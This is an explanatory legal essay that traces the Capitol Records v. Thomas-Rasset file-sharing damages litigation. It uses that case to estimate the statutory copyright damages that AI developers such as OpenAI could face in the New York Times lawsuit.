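# Capitol Records v. Thomas-Rasset and statutory damages as a measure of AI firms' copyright liability

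## The case and the damages rule behind it

*Capitol Records v. Thomas-Rasset* was a United States copyright lawsuit that six record companies filed in 2006 against Jammie Thomas-Rasset, a Minnesota woman, for sharing music over the internet. Their claim was based on 24 songs. Three juries awarded the companies damages of $9,250 per song in 2007, $80,000 in 2009 and $62,500 in 2010. Michael J. Davis, the federal judge who presided over all three trials, twice reduced the award to $2,250 per song. All of these amounts were within the range that Congress allows, even though the songs were the same throughout and the evidence changed little.

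A copyright owner may choose statutory damages, an award within a range set by law, instead of proven losses, and does not have to show that the infringement caused any loss. That suited the record companies, because a song sold online for about a dollar and nobody could say how many people had copied one from Thomas-Rasset's computer. Companies that train AI systems on other people's books, articles and songs now face the same rule. The largest estimates of AI developers' liability reach billions of dollars by multiplying a five-figure or six-figure sum for each work by hundreds of thousands of works.

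### The statute

Section 504 of the copyright statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* (2024), lets an owner who wins an infringement suit recover either actual damages plus the infringer's profits, or statutory damages. Actual damages are the loss that the owner can prove the infringement caused, and the profits are added only to the extent that this loss does not already cover them. The owner may switch to statutory damages at any time before final judgment.

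Statutory damages range from $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, "as the court considers just". If the owner proves that the infringement was willful, meaning that the infringer knew of it or recklessly disregarded it, the maximum rises to $150,000, but the minimum stays at $750, so the highest possible award is 200 times the lowest. If the infringer proves that they did not know and had no reason to know they were infringing, the court may reduce the award to as little as $200 per work.

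Congress gave no formula for deciding what award is "just". A 1976 House committee report, reprinted beneath the section in the U.S. Code, explains that a court may consider evidence of real losses and profits when choosing a figure within the range, but the owner need not supply any. The report is stricter about the number of awards, allowing only one per work however many times the infringer copied it. Several owners or registrations of one work do not add awards, and all the parts of a compilation count as one work. Thomas-Rasset infringed 24 songs, each a separate work, so the lawful total ran from $18,000 to $3.6 million.

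In 1976 Congress set the ordinary range of statutory damages at $250 to $10,000, with a maximum of $50,000 for willful infringement and a minimum of $100 for innocent infringers. It doubled all four amounts in 1988. In 1999, the year Napster popularized music sharing, it raised all but the innocent infringer's minimum by 50%.

With narrow exceptions, Section 412, also in the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, allows statutory damages only if the owner registered the work with the US Copyright Office before the infringement began or within three months of first publishing it. An owner who registers later can still sue, but only for actual damages and profits.

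A defendant owes no damages if an unlicensed use was fair, meaning lawful because of its purpose, nature, extent and effect on the market. Thomas-Rasset's lawyers raised this defense only days before her second trial, and Davis ruled that they were too late, so fair use played no part in the outcome. Congress also exempted nonprofit schools, libraries and archives, their staff, and public broadcasters from statutory damages for certain kinds of copying and broadcasting if they mistakenly believed, on reasonable grounds, that the use was fair. Commercial companies get no such exemption, though the same belief may affect whether their infringement counts as willful.

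### Why a jury sets the figure

A lawsuit over television reruns established that juries decide the amount of statutory damages, even though the statute leaves it to "the court", which sounds like a judge.

C. Elvin Feltner owned three television stations that showed series licensed from Columbia Pictures Television. The stations fell behind on their payments, and Columbia ended the licenses in October 1991, but the stations kept showing the programs. When Columbia sued and chose statutory damages, Feltner asked for a jury. The trial judge refused. He treated each episode as a separate work and counted it again if a second station had aired it. He found 440 infringements and awarded $20,000 for each, or $8.8 million in total.

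The Supreme Court reversed him in 1998, in an opinion available on FindLaw. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed that "court" in section 504(c) means a judge. But the Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in the kinds of suit that English courts of law heard in the late eighteenth century, and he found that copyright owners of that period had sued for damages before juries. A Connecticut jury awarded such damages in 1789. Three early state copyright statutes set minimum and maximum damages, much as the modern one does. So if either side demands a jury, the jury decides every issue that bears on statutory damages, including the amount.

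The jury that Feltner had sought awarded $72,000 for each of the same 440 works, or $31.68 million in all, which was 3.6 times the judge's earlier award. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the verdict in *Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc. v. Krypton Broadcasting of Birmingham, Inc.* (Pregerson, 2001). The ceiling for willful infringement was then $100,000 a work, and the stations had aired 415 of the 440 works after Columbia sued, which made willfulness hard to deny. Pregerson conceded that the sum was substantial, but it was well within the statutory range.

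### The litigation

By 2005 the record companies were looking for people who were sharing music on KaZaA, a program that let each user make a folder of files available to every other user. In *Capitol Records, Inc. v. Jammie Thomas-Rasset*, Colloton (2012) wrote for the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, that an investigation firm called MediaSentry had found a user named "tereastarr" whose folder held more than 1,700 music files. The firm took screen shots, downloaded samples and sent the user two warnings through KaZaA, but got no reply. It could not collect direct evidence that anyone else had downloaded the files.

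The firm traced the user to an internet account in Duluth, and the provider named Thomas-Rasset as the customer under subpoena. The Recording Industry Association of America, the companies' trade body, then wrote to invite her to settle. Its offer is usually reported as $5,000. She talked to the association and turned the offer down.

Most people in her position paid to settle. Her lawyers, Camara and Nesson (2012), wrote in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the industry had sued 12,500 people and sent demand letters to 5,000 more, with an average settlement of $3,500. These figures come from one side, though they draw partly on a sworn declaration by a lawyer who oversaw the industry's campaign. A few copyright owners brought thousands of suits against individuals, the reverse of a class action, in which one lawsuit decides the claims of many similarly placed owners.

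The companies sued Thomas-Rasset on April 19, 2006, over 24 of the 1,700 files. They alone chose that number, and their choice affected the scale of the case as much as any jury's decision did. If they had sued over all 1,700, and each had been a separate work with timely registration, the minimum statutory damages would have been almost $1.3 million.

At the first trial, in October 2007, she agreed that "tereastarr" was a name she used online but testified that she had never heard of KaZaA. The jurors also learned that she had written a college case study on the legality of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service. A forensic investigator told them that she had replaced her computer's hard drive after the warnings. The new drive held none of the files. The jury found willful infringement and awarded $9,250 a song, $222,000 in all.

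Davis set aside the verdict and ordered a new trial. He had instructed the jurors that making songs available on a file-sharing network infringes the owner's right to distribute them, whether or not anyone receives a copy. Months later, without a request from either side, he questioned that instruction. In *Virgin Records America, Inc v. Thomas* (the suit's original name), Davis (2008) concluded that it was wrong because distribution requires an actual transfer. The only transfers anyone could prove were MediaSentry's own downloads. He held that these could count as distribution, but the verdict form did not show whether the jurors had relied on them, on Thomas-Rasset's own downloading or on the faulty instruction, and he could not tell how the error had affected the amount of damages.

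In the same order, he pleaded with Congress to change the law for people who share files without seeking profit. He estimated that the 24 songs were equivalent to about three CDs costing less than $54, so the jury had awarded more than 4,000 times their price. He thought damages of more than a hundred times the price would be enough to deter people. But a hundred times $54 is $5,400, and the statute requires at least $18,000 for 24 works. By his reasoning, the statutory minimum was itself part of the problem.

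At the second trial, in June 2009, the jury received a narrower instruction that did not mention making songs available. The companies presented substantially the same evidence, but Thomas-Rasset now suggested that her children or a former boyfriend might have used KaZaA. This jury also found willful infringement, and it awarded $80,000 a song, more than eight times the first jury's figure, for a total of $1.92 million. Jurors do not give reasons for such awards, and it is only a guess that her attempt to shift the blame angered them.

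Thomas-Rasset asked for a remittitur, a judge's reduction of an excessive verdict, which the plaintiff may reject in favor of a new trial. Her lawyers compared the $80,000 per song with the $1.29 that a song cost on iTunes, a ratio of about 62,000 to 1. The companies replied that the price of one download was the wrong measure, because she had made her folder available to millions of KaZaA users. A Sony Music lawyer had testified that anyone who wanted a license to give songs away online without limit would have to buy the whole record company, but he could not say how many people had copied anything from her. The companies also argued that after *Feltner* no judge could change the amount.

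Davis granted the remittitur in January 2010 (*Capitol Records Inc. v. Jammie Thomas-Rasset*, U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2010). He held that the Seventh Amendment required only that the companies have the option of another jury. He called $2 million for 24 songs "simply shocking" when the infringer was a consumer who wanted free music. The rule on remittitur allowed him to reduce the award only to the most that a reasonable jury could have awarded, not to the sum he thought best. He began with the $750 minimum, decided that she deserved more because she had infringed willfully and lied on the witness stand, and settled on three times the minimum. He took the multiplier from other federal statutes, which often allow triple damages for willful wrongs. He acknowledged that the Copyright Act has no such provision. Nothing in the evidence supported a multiplier of three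 over two or ten.

The result was $54,000. The companies offered to settle for $25,000, and Thomas-Rasset declined. They then refused the remittitur and took their new trial.

The third jury, in November 2010, decided only the amount of damages. Davis told the jurors to consider, among other things, Thomas-Rasset's willfulness, any profit she had made, the value of the copyrights and the need to deter her and others, but not how much weight to give each factor. They awarded $62,500 a song, or $1.5 million in total. The first jury's $9,250 a song appears to be the outlier, though three verdicts are not much to judge from.

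Another remittitur would have been futile, because the companies had shown that they would refuse it and Davis would have faced the same problem after a fourth trial. In July 2011, he therefore relied on the constitutional guarantee of due process, which bars awards wholly out of proportion to the offense. He held that $2,250 a song was the most the Constitution allowed (*Capitol Records, Inc. v. Jammie Thomas-Rasset*, U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2011). The companies appealed, and in September 2012 the Eighth Circuit rejected his reading of the Constitution and ordered a judgment of $222,000. Thomas-Rasset asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the Constitution limits statutory damages for downloading music. On March 18, 2013, the Court declined to hear the case, which left the judgment in place without endorsing it.

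| Date | Total | Per song | Who set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | $222,000 | $9,250 | First jury |
| June 2009 | $1,920,000 | $80,000 | Second jury |
| January 2010 | $54,000 | $2,250 | Judge Davis, by remittitur |
| November 2010 | $1,500,000 | $62,500 | Third jury |
| July 2011 | $54,000 | $2,250 | Judge Davis, as the constitutional maximum |
| September 2012 | $222,000 | $9,250 | Eighth Circuit, at the companies' request |

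The highest figure is about 36 times the lowest. The juries' awards alone differ by a factor of almost nine. Nobody misapplied the statutory range, which extends well below the lowest figure and well above the highest.

The final sum matches the first verdict because the companies asked for that amount. They could have tried to restore a $1.5 million verdict, but they gave up almost $1.3 million of it for what Colloton called tactical reasons. They wanted a precedent that making songs available is itself infringement. Such a ruling from the Eighth Circuit would have reinstated the first verdict and given the companies a rule to use against every file sharer whose uploads they could not trace. Thomas-Rasset did not object, since the request capped her debt at $222,000. She even offered to accept an order forbidding her to make the companies' songs available.

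The court granted the companies the damages and the order they requested but set no precedent on whether the 2007 jury instruction was right. Colloton explained that appeals courts review judgments, and the later verdicts were enough to support everything the companies had requested. He did not rule on the larger awards either, writing that there would be time enough to consider a multimillion-dollar award for noncommercial sharing if a jury ever returned one. Two juries in this case had already awarded $1.92 million and $1.5 million, but neither award was before him, and no appeals court ever approved either.

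## Estimating an AI firm's exposure, with New York Times v. OpenAI as the example

By Thomas-Rasset's third trial, only the award per song was still in dispute. In a suit against an AI developer, the two sides usually dispute liability and the number of works as well, so an estimate of what the developer might owe has three terms:

*expected exposure = probability of liability × number of eligible works × per-work award*

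The result is an average over possible outcomes. A company with a one-in-four chance of owing $4 billion, and otherwise owing nothing, has an expected exposure of $1 billion. The theoretical maximum, the number of works multiplied by $150,000, assumes that the company loses and owes the highest award the law allows for every work.

The three terms depend on one another. A court may find that training a model on articles is lawful but that reproducing them in a chatbot's answers is not, and far fewer articles appear in answers than in training data. A careful estimate therefore requires multiplying the terms separately for each kind of copying and counting each work only once.

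### The probability of liability

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft on December 27, 2023. The newspaper's *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges two main kinds of copying. First, it says the companies copied millions of Times articles to train the language models behind their chatbots, and gave Times material particular emphasis. Second, it says the chatbots can recite articles word for word or summarize them closely, sometimes after finding them through Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The Times demands "billions of dollars in statutory and actual damages", though it cannot collect both for the same infringement.

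The case is now consolidated with suits by book authors and other news publishers before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. On September 4, 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the news publishers all asked him for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reported on November 11 that Stein had not yet taken up fair use and had just accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. If he leaves questions for a jury, the trial could come in 2027, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026).

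The two most important of the four fair use factors in this case are the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the originals. OpenAI argues in its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) that training serves a new purpose, because it extracts facts and patterns of language that nobody owns, and that its models almost never reproduce the articles. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 verbatim reproductions of the publishers' articles. Another OpenAI expert, the economist Avi Goldfarb, compared individual users' browsing and found that people who started using ChatGPT did not visit the publishers' sites any less.

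The publishers argue that chatbots answer questions that readers used to bring to news sites. According to Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade body, the publishers lead with the Supreme Court's 2023 *Warhol* decision, which counted against a use that served the same commercial purpose as the original. Their evidence includes Microsoft's records showing that people clicked through to news sites less often from its chatbot than from ordinary Bing searches, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. The size of the difference is redacted in the public filings. OpenAI also points out that the Times's revenue has grown since ChatGPT appeared, but that is weak evidence, because revenue might have grown faster without ChatGPT. Goldfarb's comparison of users is more direct evidence, though he did it for the defendant.

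Two federal judges in California ruled in June 2025 that training language models on books was fair use, one in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and the other in *Kadrey v. Meta*. The *Kadrey* ruling helps OpenAI less than its outcome suggests. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had offered little evidence of harm, but he also wrote that developers "will generally need to pay copyright holders", since a model trained on books can flood the market with competing books even if it copies no sentence from any of them. The news publishers have tried to supply evidence of this kind of harm, called market dilution. They calculate that a million 500-word articles would cost about $6,800 to generate at OpenAI's published prices, and they describe an operation with four employees that runs 200 AI-written publications. These facts show that dilution would be cheap, but not how many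 readers the Times has lost to it.

The US government has taken OpenAI's side. In the *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed on September 1, Justice Department lawyers called Chhabria's theory "deeply flawed". They argued that training and output are separate uses, that training shows nothing to the public, and that output competes unlawfully only if it closely resembles protected text. They cited Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked, and wrote that by Chhabria's logic she would have owed Hemingway something every time she published. But Chhabria's concern was with scale, and Didion could not produce a million articles for $6,800. The statement does not bind Stein, and the lawyers openly stated the government's interest in American dominance in AI. The publishers asked Stein to give the statement no weight, arguing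 that the department had ignored the evidence and the views of the Copyright Office (PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026)).

One AI developer, Ross Intelligence, has lost on fair use in a trial court. Ross used summaries of legal points from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service, to train a search tool. In February 2025, Judge Bibas rejected Ross's fair use defense, reversing much of his own earlier ruling (Bibas, 2025, *Memorandum Opinion*). The tool competed directly with Westlaw and did not generate text, so the facts were worse for Ross than they are for OpenAI. Ross appealed to the Third Circuit, whose rulings do not bind a judge in New York.

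Judge Stein must follow the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York. In 2015 that court allowed Google to scan whole books for a search engine that displayed short snippets, and OpenAI relies heavily on the decision. The plaintiffs' experts in the Google case extracted 16% of a book through snippets. The news publishers' experts could extract text from only a few articles, and got less than 4.4% of each on average. But Google's search engine did not write anything that could compete with the books. The Times therefore has some basis for arguing that its case is different, and a probability of liability for training close to zero or one is hard to defend.

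Liability for output has to be calculated separately. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which supports neither side, told Stein that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. The experts on both sides initially identified 68 alleged reproductions in 108 million conversations. If those were the only infringements, and each involved a different article, the theoretical maximum for all the publishers together would be $10.2 million.

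The number rises if it includes articles that the publishers' experts deliberately extracted. The experts used more than 250 million prompts and some models that are not public, and got partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of the articles they tested for. The same share of the Times's articles would be at most about 157,000. Davis held that downloads by the record companies' own investigators could count against Thomas-Rasset, but those investigators used KaZaA as any member of the public could, while the publishers' experts had special access to some models.

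### Which works count

The five groups of news publishers have listed more than 10.8 million works. OpenAI replies that the publishers' own experts find only 6.3 million of them in its training data. The Times accounts for 6,030,928 of the listed works, with dates from 1928 to 2024. For now, the Times seeks a ruling without trial only on articles that closely match the defendants' copies, meaning that at least 80% of an article's three-word sequences appear in the copy and the two share a run of 16 words. It would leave the other articles to a jury.

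The publishers allege infringement at five stages, including the collection of articles, training and output, and OpenAI has trained many models. But the publishers can recover only one award per article, even if the article went through every stage for every model. If OpenAI and Microsoft are jointly liable for an article, they owe one award between them.

The registration requirement removes far more works from most estimates. Samuelson (2024) pointed out in *How to Think About Remedies in the Generative AI Copyright Cases* that most members of the proposed class actions against AI developers could not claim statutory damages because they had not registered their works in time. She named the Times as one of three plaintiffs that might qualify, since it registers its work regularly. The newspaper now says it has registered over 10 million works. The Second Circuit treats a series of similar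 infringements as beginning with the first, so an owner who registered an article after OpenAI had trained one model on it probably could not claim statutory damages for training the next one.

The hardest question is what counts as one work. A compilation counts as one work, and the Second Circuit has applied this rule to music albums. In *Bryant v. Media Right Productions* (2010), two songwriters had issued their songs as albums. The court allowed one award per album, even though the defendants had also sold the songs singly and each song might have had its own copyright. In *EMI Christian Music Group v. MP3tunes* (2016), the record companies had sold songs individually as well as on albums, and the court allowed an award for each of those songs. In New York, then, the number of awards depends on how the owner issued the work. Several other appeals courts ask whether each part has its own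 economic value, which tends to produce more awards.

Suppose a newspaper publishes an issue with 200 articles and registers everything in time, and an AI developer willfully copies all of it. A jury could award statutory damages of $750 to $150,000 if the whole issue counts as one work, or $150,000 to $30 million if each article counts as a separate work.

OpenAI has a good textual argument for counting each issue, rather than each article, as one work. The Copyright Act defines compilations to include collective works, and its first example of a collective work is a periodical issue. Readers also usually pay the Times for a subscription, whereas listeners could buy a song on its own. The Times can answer that it publishes each article on its own web page, much as the record companies in *MP3tunes* released single songs. That argument is strongest for recent journalism, because two-thirds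 of the articles in the case were published before 1981, when they appeared only as parts of a printed paper. The Times can reply that readers have long been able to open old articles individually in its online archive, but *Bryant* and *MP3tunes* do not settle whether a later separate release is enough. The publishers have asked Stein to rule that damages should be counted per article.

The table shows how much depends on his answer. It assumes that the defendants are liable for every article the Times has listed and that the Times registered them all in time. The number of issues, about 35,400, is a rough count based on one a day for 97 years.

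| Per-work award | Counting articles | Counting issues |
|---|---|---|
| $750 (minimum) | $4.5 billion | $27 million |
| $9,250 (first Thomas-Rasset jury) | $55.8 billion | $327 million |
| $30,000 (maximum if not willful) | $181 billion | $1.06 billion |
| $150,000 (maximum if willful) | $905 billion | $5.3 billion |

If Stein counts articles, the Times's demand for "billions" is close to the least it could receive on these assumptions. If he counts issues, it could receive billions only with a finding of willfulness or an award near the ordinary maximum. Assuming an arbitrary 30% chance of liability, the expected exposure at the minimum award is about $1.4 billion if he counts articles and $8 million if he counts issues.

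### The award per work

Whether a jury would choose anything like $9,250 a work for an AI developer depends on the considerations that Davis gave Thomas-Rasset's third jury.

Profit and deterrence favor a higher figure. Thomas-Rasset earned nothing from sharing music, whereas OpenAI and Microsoft sell products built on their models, and the Times claims that those products helped add a trillion dollars to Microsoft's market value in a year. An award of $222,000 was more than enough to deter a private person, but it would not affect either company. Deterrence depends on the total award, however, and with six million works even a small award for each would add up to a large sum, so a jury could deter OpenAI with less than $9,250 an article.

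The value of the copyrights is harder to judge. Thomas-Rasset offered complete songs to anyone on KaZaA, and each download could replace a sale. Training makes no article available to the public, and OpenAI's models rarely reproduce one. So the Times's loss is mainly the license fee OpenAI did not pay, plus any readers who now get their news from a chatbot. The newspaper's chief executive has put its costs at close to $2 billion a year for about half a million works, or roughly $4,000 each. An award of $150,000 per work would be more than 37 times that average, and most of the works in the suit are decades old.

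An AI developer usually has a stronger defense against a finding of willfulness than Thomas-Rasset, who ignored warnings and lied in court. It is hard to call a company reckless for believing that training is fair use when two federal judges and the Justice Department have agreed. Without willfulness, the lower cap on statutory damages applies. A closer fair use question therefore lowers the estimate in two ways, by making OpenAI less likely to lose and by reducing what a jury is likely to award if it does.

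This defense is weaker where the company knew it had no right to the copies it used. The publishers say that OpenAI obtained a research collection of more than 1.8 million Times articles, covering 1987 to 2007, under a license for noncommercial use only. In the *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026), the book authors in the consolidated case accuse OpenAI of using pirated sources. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) argues that acquiring the material is not a separate use to be judged by itself, and that its source matters only to the question of market harm. Even if Stein agrees, a jury deciding damages could still hold the source against the company.

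Samuelson argued in 2024 that extremely large awards would be difficult to justify. Congress created statutory damages partly for owners who cannot easily prove their losses, and she thought a modest multiple of the actual loss might be sensible even for willful infringement. Most training data came from the open internet, so the loss from training might be tiny or nonexistent, while the sums claimed could bankrupt most AI companies. This is a strong argument against awarding $9,250 an article, and a stronger one against $150,000. But a jury cannot award less than the statutory minimum, which is $4.5 billion for the Times's full list. The jury's discretion mattered much more in Thomas-Rasset's case, where the minimum was $18,000, less than a tenth of the smallest verdict.

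Thomas-Rasset does not appear to be a standard reference in this debate. Samuelson did not mention the case, and neither OpenAI nor the Justice Department cited it in their September filings, which were mainly about fair use. The 2019 verdict against Cox, an internet provider whose customers had shared music, is a closer precedent in scale. A Virginia jury awarded $1 billion for 10,017 works, or almost $100,000 each, but an appeals court threw out the award in 2024, so it is no firmer a guide. Both verdicts show that juries will sometimes go far above the minimum, but neither jury considered millions of works.

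Any of these totals could rise because the news publishers also accuse OpenAI of removing copyright notices, bylines and similar information from articles while preparing its training data. Statutory damages for such removal run from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, even if the work was never registered. In April 2025, Judge Stein let the Daily News publishers and the Center for Investigative Reporting pursue such claims against OpenAI but found the Times's version inadequate (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). The removal must be intentional and must help to cause or hide an infringement, so OpenAI argues that the claim fails if training is fair use.

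These awards also depend heavily on what one counts. Programmers who sued over GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, put their damages for missing copyright information above $9 billion. Samuelson explained that they assumed each of 1.2 million users received one unlawful output, counted three violations per output, and multiplied by the $2,500 minimum.

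## Whether a court would reduce the total

An AI developer that lost at trial could ask the court to reduce the jury's award, either through remittitur or by arguing that the award exceeded the due process limit. The two routes have very different consequences for the plaintiff.

A plaintiff can reject a remittitur and insist on a new trial. The record companies did that in 2010, and the next jury awarded them almost 28 times the $54,000 Judge Davis had set. In 2011 Davis relied on due process instead and entered a smaller judgment, which the companies could appeal but could not reject in favor of a fourth trial.

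A judge also cannot use remittitur to reduce an award below the least a jury could lawfully have given, which is normally $750 a work. If the Times won on its full list, with each article counted as a work, that minimum would be $4.5 billion. A court could go lower only on constitutional grounds.

### The Eighth Circuit's reasoning

The constitutional test comes from *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919), in which the Supreme Court considered an Arkansas law that let passengers collect $50 to $300 from a railroad that overcharged them. The railroad had charged a passenger 66 cents too much, and she had won $75, about 114 times the overcharge. The Court upheld the award. It held that an award is unconstitutional only if it is so harsh that it is "wholly disproportioned to the offense" and plainly unreasonable, and that legislatures have wide latitude in setting the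 amounts.

Colloton agreed with Davis that *Williams* was the right test. Thomas-Rasset wanted a stricter one, which the Supreme Court had developed for punitive damages in *BMW v. Gore* (1996) and *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003). That test requires judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how far the award exceeds the actual or potential harm, and what civil penalties the law sets for comparable conduct. Klotz (2024) points out in *Questions Persist After Ruling Skirts $925M TCPA Award Issue* that the Court wrote in *State Farm* that punitive damages of more than four times the compensation might be close to the constitutional line. Davis had valued the 24 songs at less than $54. Four times $54 is $216, so if harm were measured by the price of the music, even the $18,000 minimum would be far over the line.

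Colloton gave two reasons for refusing to apply the punitive damages test to statutory damages. The Supreme Court limits punitive damages partly because people deserve fair notice of how severely the law may punish them, and people already have that notice from the range set in the Copyright Act. He also thought two of the test's three considerations would be "nonsensical" here. Judges cannot sensibly compare an award with the actual harm, because Congress created statutory damages for cases in which nobody can calculate the harm, or with the civil penalty, because the award is itself that penalty.

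The second reason is stronger than the first. The statute gave Thomas-Rasset little notice of what she might owe, since damages for 24 songs could range from $18,000 to $3.6 million. Pamela Samuelson and Tara Wheatland had argued in *Statutory Damages in Copyright Law* (2009) that awards were often arbitrary and sometimes grossly excessive because courts had developed so little guidance on where in the range an award should fall. They wanted courts to supply that guidance and to apply the principles of the punitive damages cases. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, the Internet Archive and several library associations supported Thomas-Rasset in the appeal. The Department of Justice defended the statute in its *Brief for United States as Intervenor/Cross-Appellee* (2012) and argued that *Williams* governed.

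Thomas-Rasset also argued that even $750 a song was unconstitutional, because the companies had shown the harm from file sharing in general but not the harm from hers. Davis had also thought that an award must bear some relation to actual damages. Colloton replied that the Supreme Court had rejected that comparison in *Williams* (1919), which allows a legislature to fit the penalty to the public wrong instead of the private injury, as if the money were going to the state. He cited trial evidence that the recording industry's revenue had halved between 1999 and 2006, which the companies blamed on piracy, and he adopted the *Williams* Court's concern about "numberless opportunities for committing the offense".

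That reasoning fits file sharing better than it fits AI training. Millions of people shared music and the industry caught few of them, so one can defend a penalty well above the harm any one person did. Only a small number of companies train large language models, and copyright owners have had no trouble finding them. But an AI developer cannot use the fact that mattered most to Davis, that Thomas-Rasset was a consumer and not a business. That fact was not enough even for her, and Colloton pointed out that the statute covers people who infringe without seeking profit and that Congress knew about such infringers when it raised the damages range in 1999.

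Finally, Colloton rejected Davis's cap of three times the minimum, which Davis had borrowed from other federal statutes. Colloton wrote that Congress had thought triple damages appropriate for particular kinds of cases, such as antitrust, and that those statutes didn't create a constitutional rule for copyright. He added that $9,250 was toward the lower end of the range (about 6% of the maximum). He reasoned that if the Constitution forbade that amount for a willful infringer who had tried to hide her conduct, the statute could hardly ever apply to noncommercial infringement.

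### Joel Tenenbaum's case

Joel Tenenbaum, the only other file sharer whose case reached a similar stage, did no better. Loeb & Loeb's *Sony BMG Music Entertainment v. Tenenbaum* (2013) recounts that he downloaded and shared as many as 5,000 songs over several years, despite warnings from his father, his college and the record companies. The companies sued over 30 of the songs, and a Massachusetts jury awarded $22,500 a song, or $675,000.

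Judge Nancy Gertner applied the punitive damages cases in 2010 and cut the $675,000 award to $67,500. That was $2,250 a song, the same figure Davis reached, and he relied partly on her decision in his own constitutional ruling. *Sony BMG Music v. Tenenbaum* (2011), a decision of the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of New England, explained that she had skipped remittitur because she assumed Sony would refuse it. The court restored the $675,000 and sent the case back because a judge should try remittitur before deciding a constitutional question. Gertner had retired by then. Her successor on the case, Judge Rya Zobel, refused a remittitur and found the full award constitutional under *Williams*. The First Circuit affirmed her decision in *Sony BMG Music Entertainment v. Tenenbaum* (Howard, 2013).

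So two appeals courts have rejected the idea that $2,250 a song is the constitutional maximum. Neither was looking at a total above $675,000.

### The 1,000-song hypothetical

Thomas-Rasset also argued that if the companies had sued over 1,000 songs instead of 24, she would have owed $9.25 million at $9,250 per song. That total would be obviously excessive, she said, so the rate must be excessive for 24 songs too. The court's answer to this argument matters more to AI developers than anything else in the opinion.

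Colloton rejected the inference from the $9.25 million total to the actual award, without defending the larger figure. He wrote that the absolute amount of an award, "not just the amount per violation", matters to whether it is oppressive. If the companies had sued over 1,000 recordings, a jury "may well have considered" their number and the size of the total in deciding what to award for each.

This defeated Thomas-Rasset's argument, but it also undercuts estimates that multiply the $9,250 from her case by the number of works an AI developer copied. At that rate, a developer that copied 500,000 books, each a separate work with timely registration, would owe $4.6 billion, more than 20,000 times what Thomas-Rasset owed. But the first jury chose $9,250 for 24 songs, when it could work out that the total would be $222,000, and nobody asked it what it would award per song for 500,000 songs. A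 jury that thought $1 billion was enough to punish the developer would award $2,000 a book, and one that thought the statutory minimum was enough would award $375 million in total.

The statutory minimum limits how far the award per work can fall. If the companies had sued over all 1,700 files in Thomas-Rasset's folder, a jury that still wanted her to pay $222,000 would have needed to award about $131 a file, which is less than the statute allows for willful infringement. With enough works, the minimum determines the total, even if the jury thinks a smaller award would be proportionate.

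Colloton wrote that a jury might take the number of works into account, but he did not require it to, and the evidence that juries do so is mixed. The $1 billion verdict against Cox, the internet provider, covered more than 400 times as many works as Thomas-Rasset's case, yet the award per work was higher than any of her three juries chose. *Sony Music Entertainment v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (4th Cir. 2024) gives the award as $99,830.29 for each of 10,017 works. That figure is $1 billion divided by 10,017, rounded to the nearest cent, so the jurors almost certainly picked the total first. If so, they would have awarded about $50,000 per work for twice as many works, as Colloton imagined a jury might. But they started from a very large total, and an estimate of an AI developer's exposure has to allow for a jury that does the same.

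### When the minimum itself produces a huge total

The best evidence on how courts treat very large totals comes from suits over unwanted phone calls. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act lets people collect at least $500 per call for certain automated calls made without their consent, and a company can make a million such calls cheaply.

ViSalus, which sold weight-loss products, made 1,850,440 automated calls to win back former customers and sellers. In 2019 a jury in Oregon found that all of the calls were illegal. At the statutory minimum of $500 a call, damages came to $925,220,000. The trial judge refused to reduce them, reasoning that Congress was entitled to set the amount per call and that due process did not require him to consider the total.

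Tallman (2022) disagreed in *Wakefield v. ViSalus*, holding for the Ninth Circuit that a total can be unconstitutional even when the amount for each violation is lawful, because multiplication can make an award far larger than compensation or deterrence requires. He sent the case back for the lower court to weigh seven factors: the award to each plaintiff, the total, the nature and persistence of the violations, the defendant's culpability, awards in similar cases, whether the violations were substantive or technical, and the circumstances of the case. But he warned that a total would fail the test "only very rarely" when the individual amounts passed. Congress can also cap totals when it wants to, as it did for class actions against debt collectors, where damages are limited to $500,000 or 1% of the collector's net worth, whichever is less. Section 504 of the copyright statute has no such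 cap.

Klotz reports that in February 2024 the trial judge postponed the constitutional question until class members had filed claims. He expected 15% or fewer to file, and thought he could return some or all of the unclaimed money to ViSalus. Fifteen percent of the award is about $139 million, and he did not explain why that sum would be constitutional. No later ruling on the question appears to have been reported. Returning unclaimed money would not work in a suit like the Times's, because a single plaintiff would claim everything.

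The Eighth Circuit went further in *Golan v. FreeEats.com* (2019), another class action over automated calls. The statutory minimum for about 3.2 million calls was $1.6 billion. The trial judge cut it to $10 a call, or $32 million, and the Eighth Circuit, which had rejected Davis's reduction, upheld this one. The legal news site JD Supra noted that the first Oregon ruling in the ViSalus case was inconsistent with *Golan*. *Golan* is the best precedent an AI developer has, because an appeals court approved an award of 2% of the statutory minimum. The same percentage of the Times's $4.5 billion minimum would be about $90 million, though *Golan* does not require a judge to use that percentage again.

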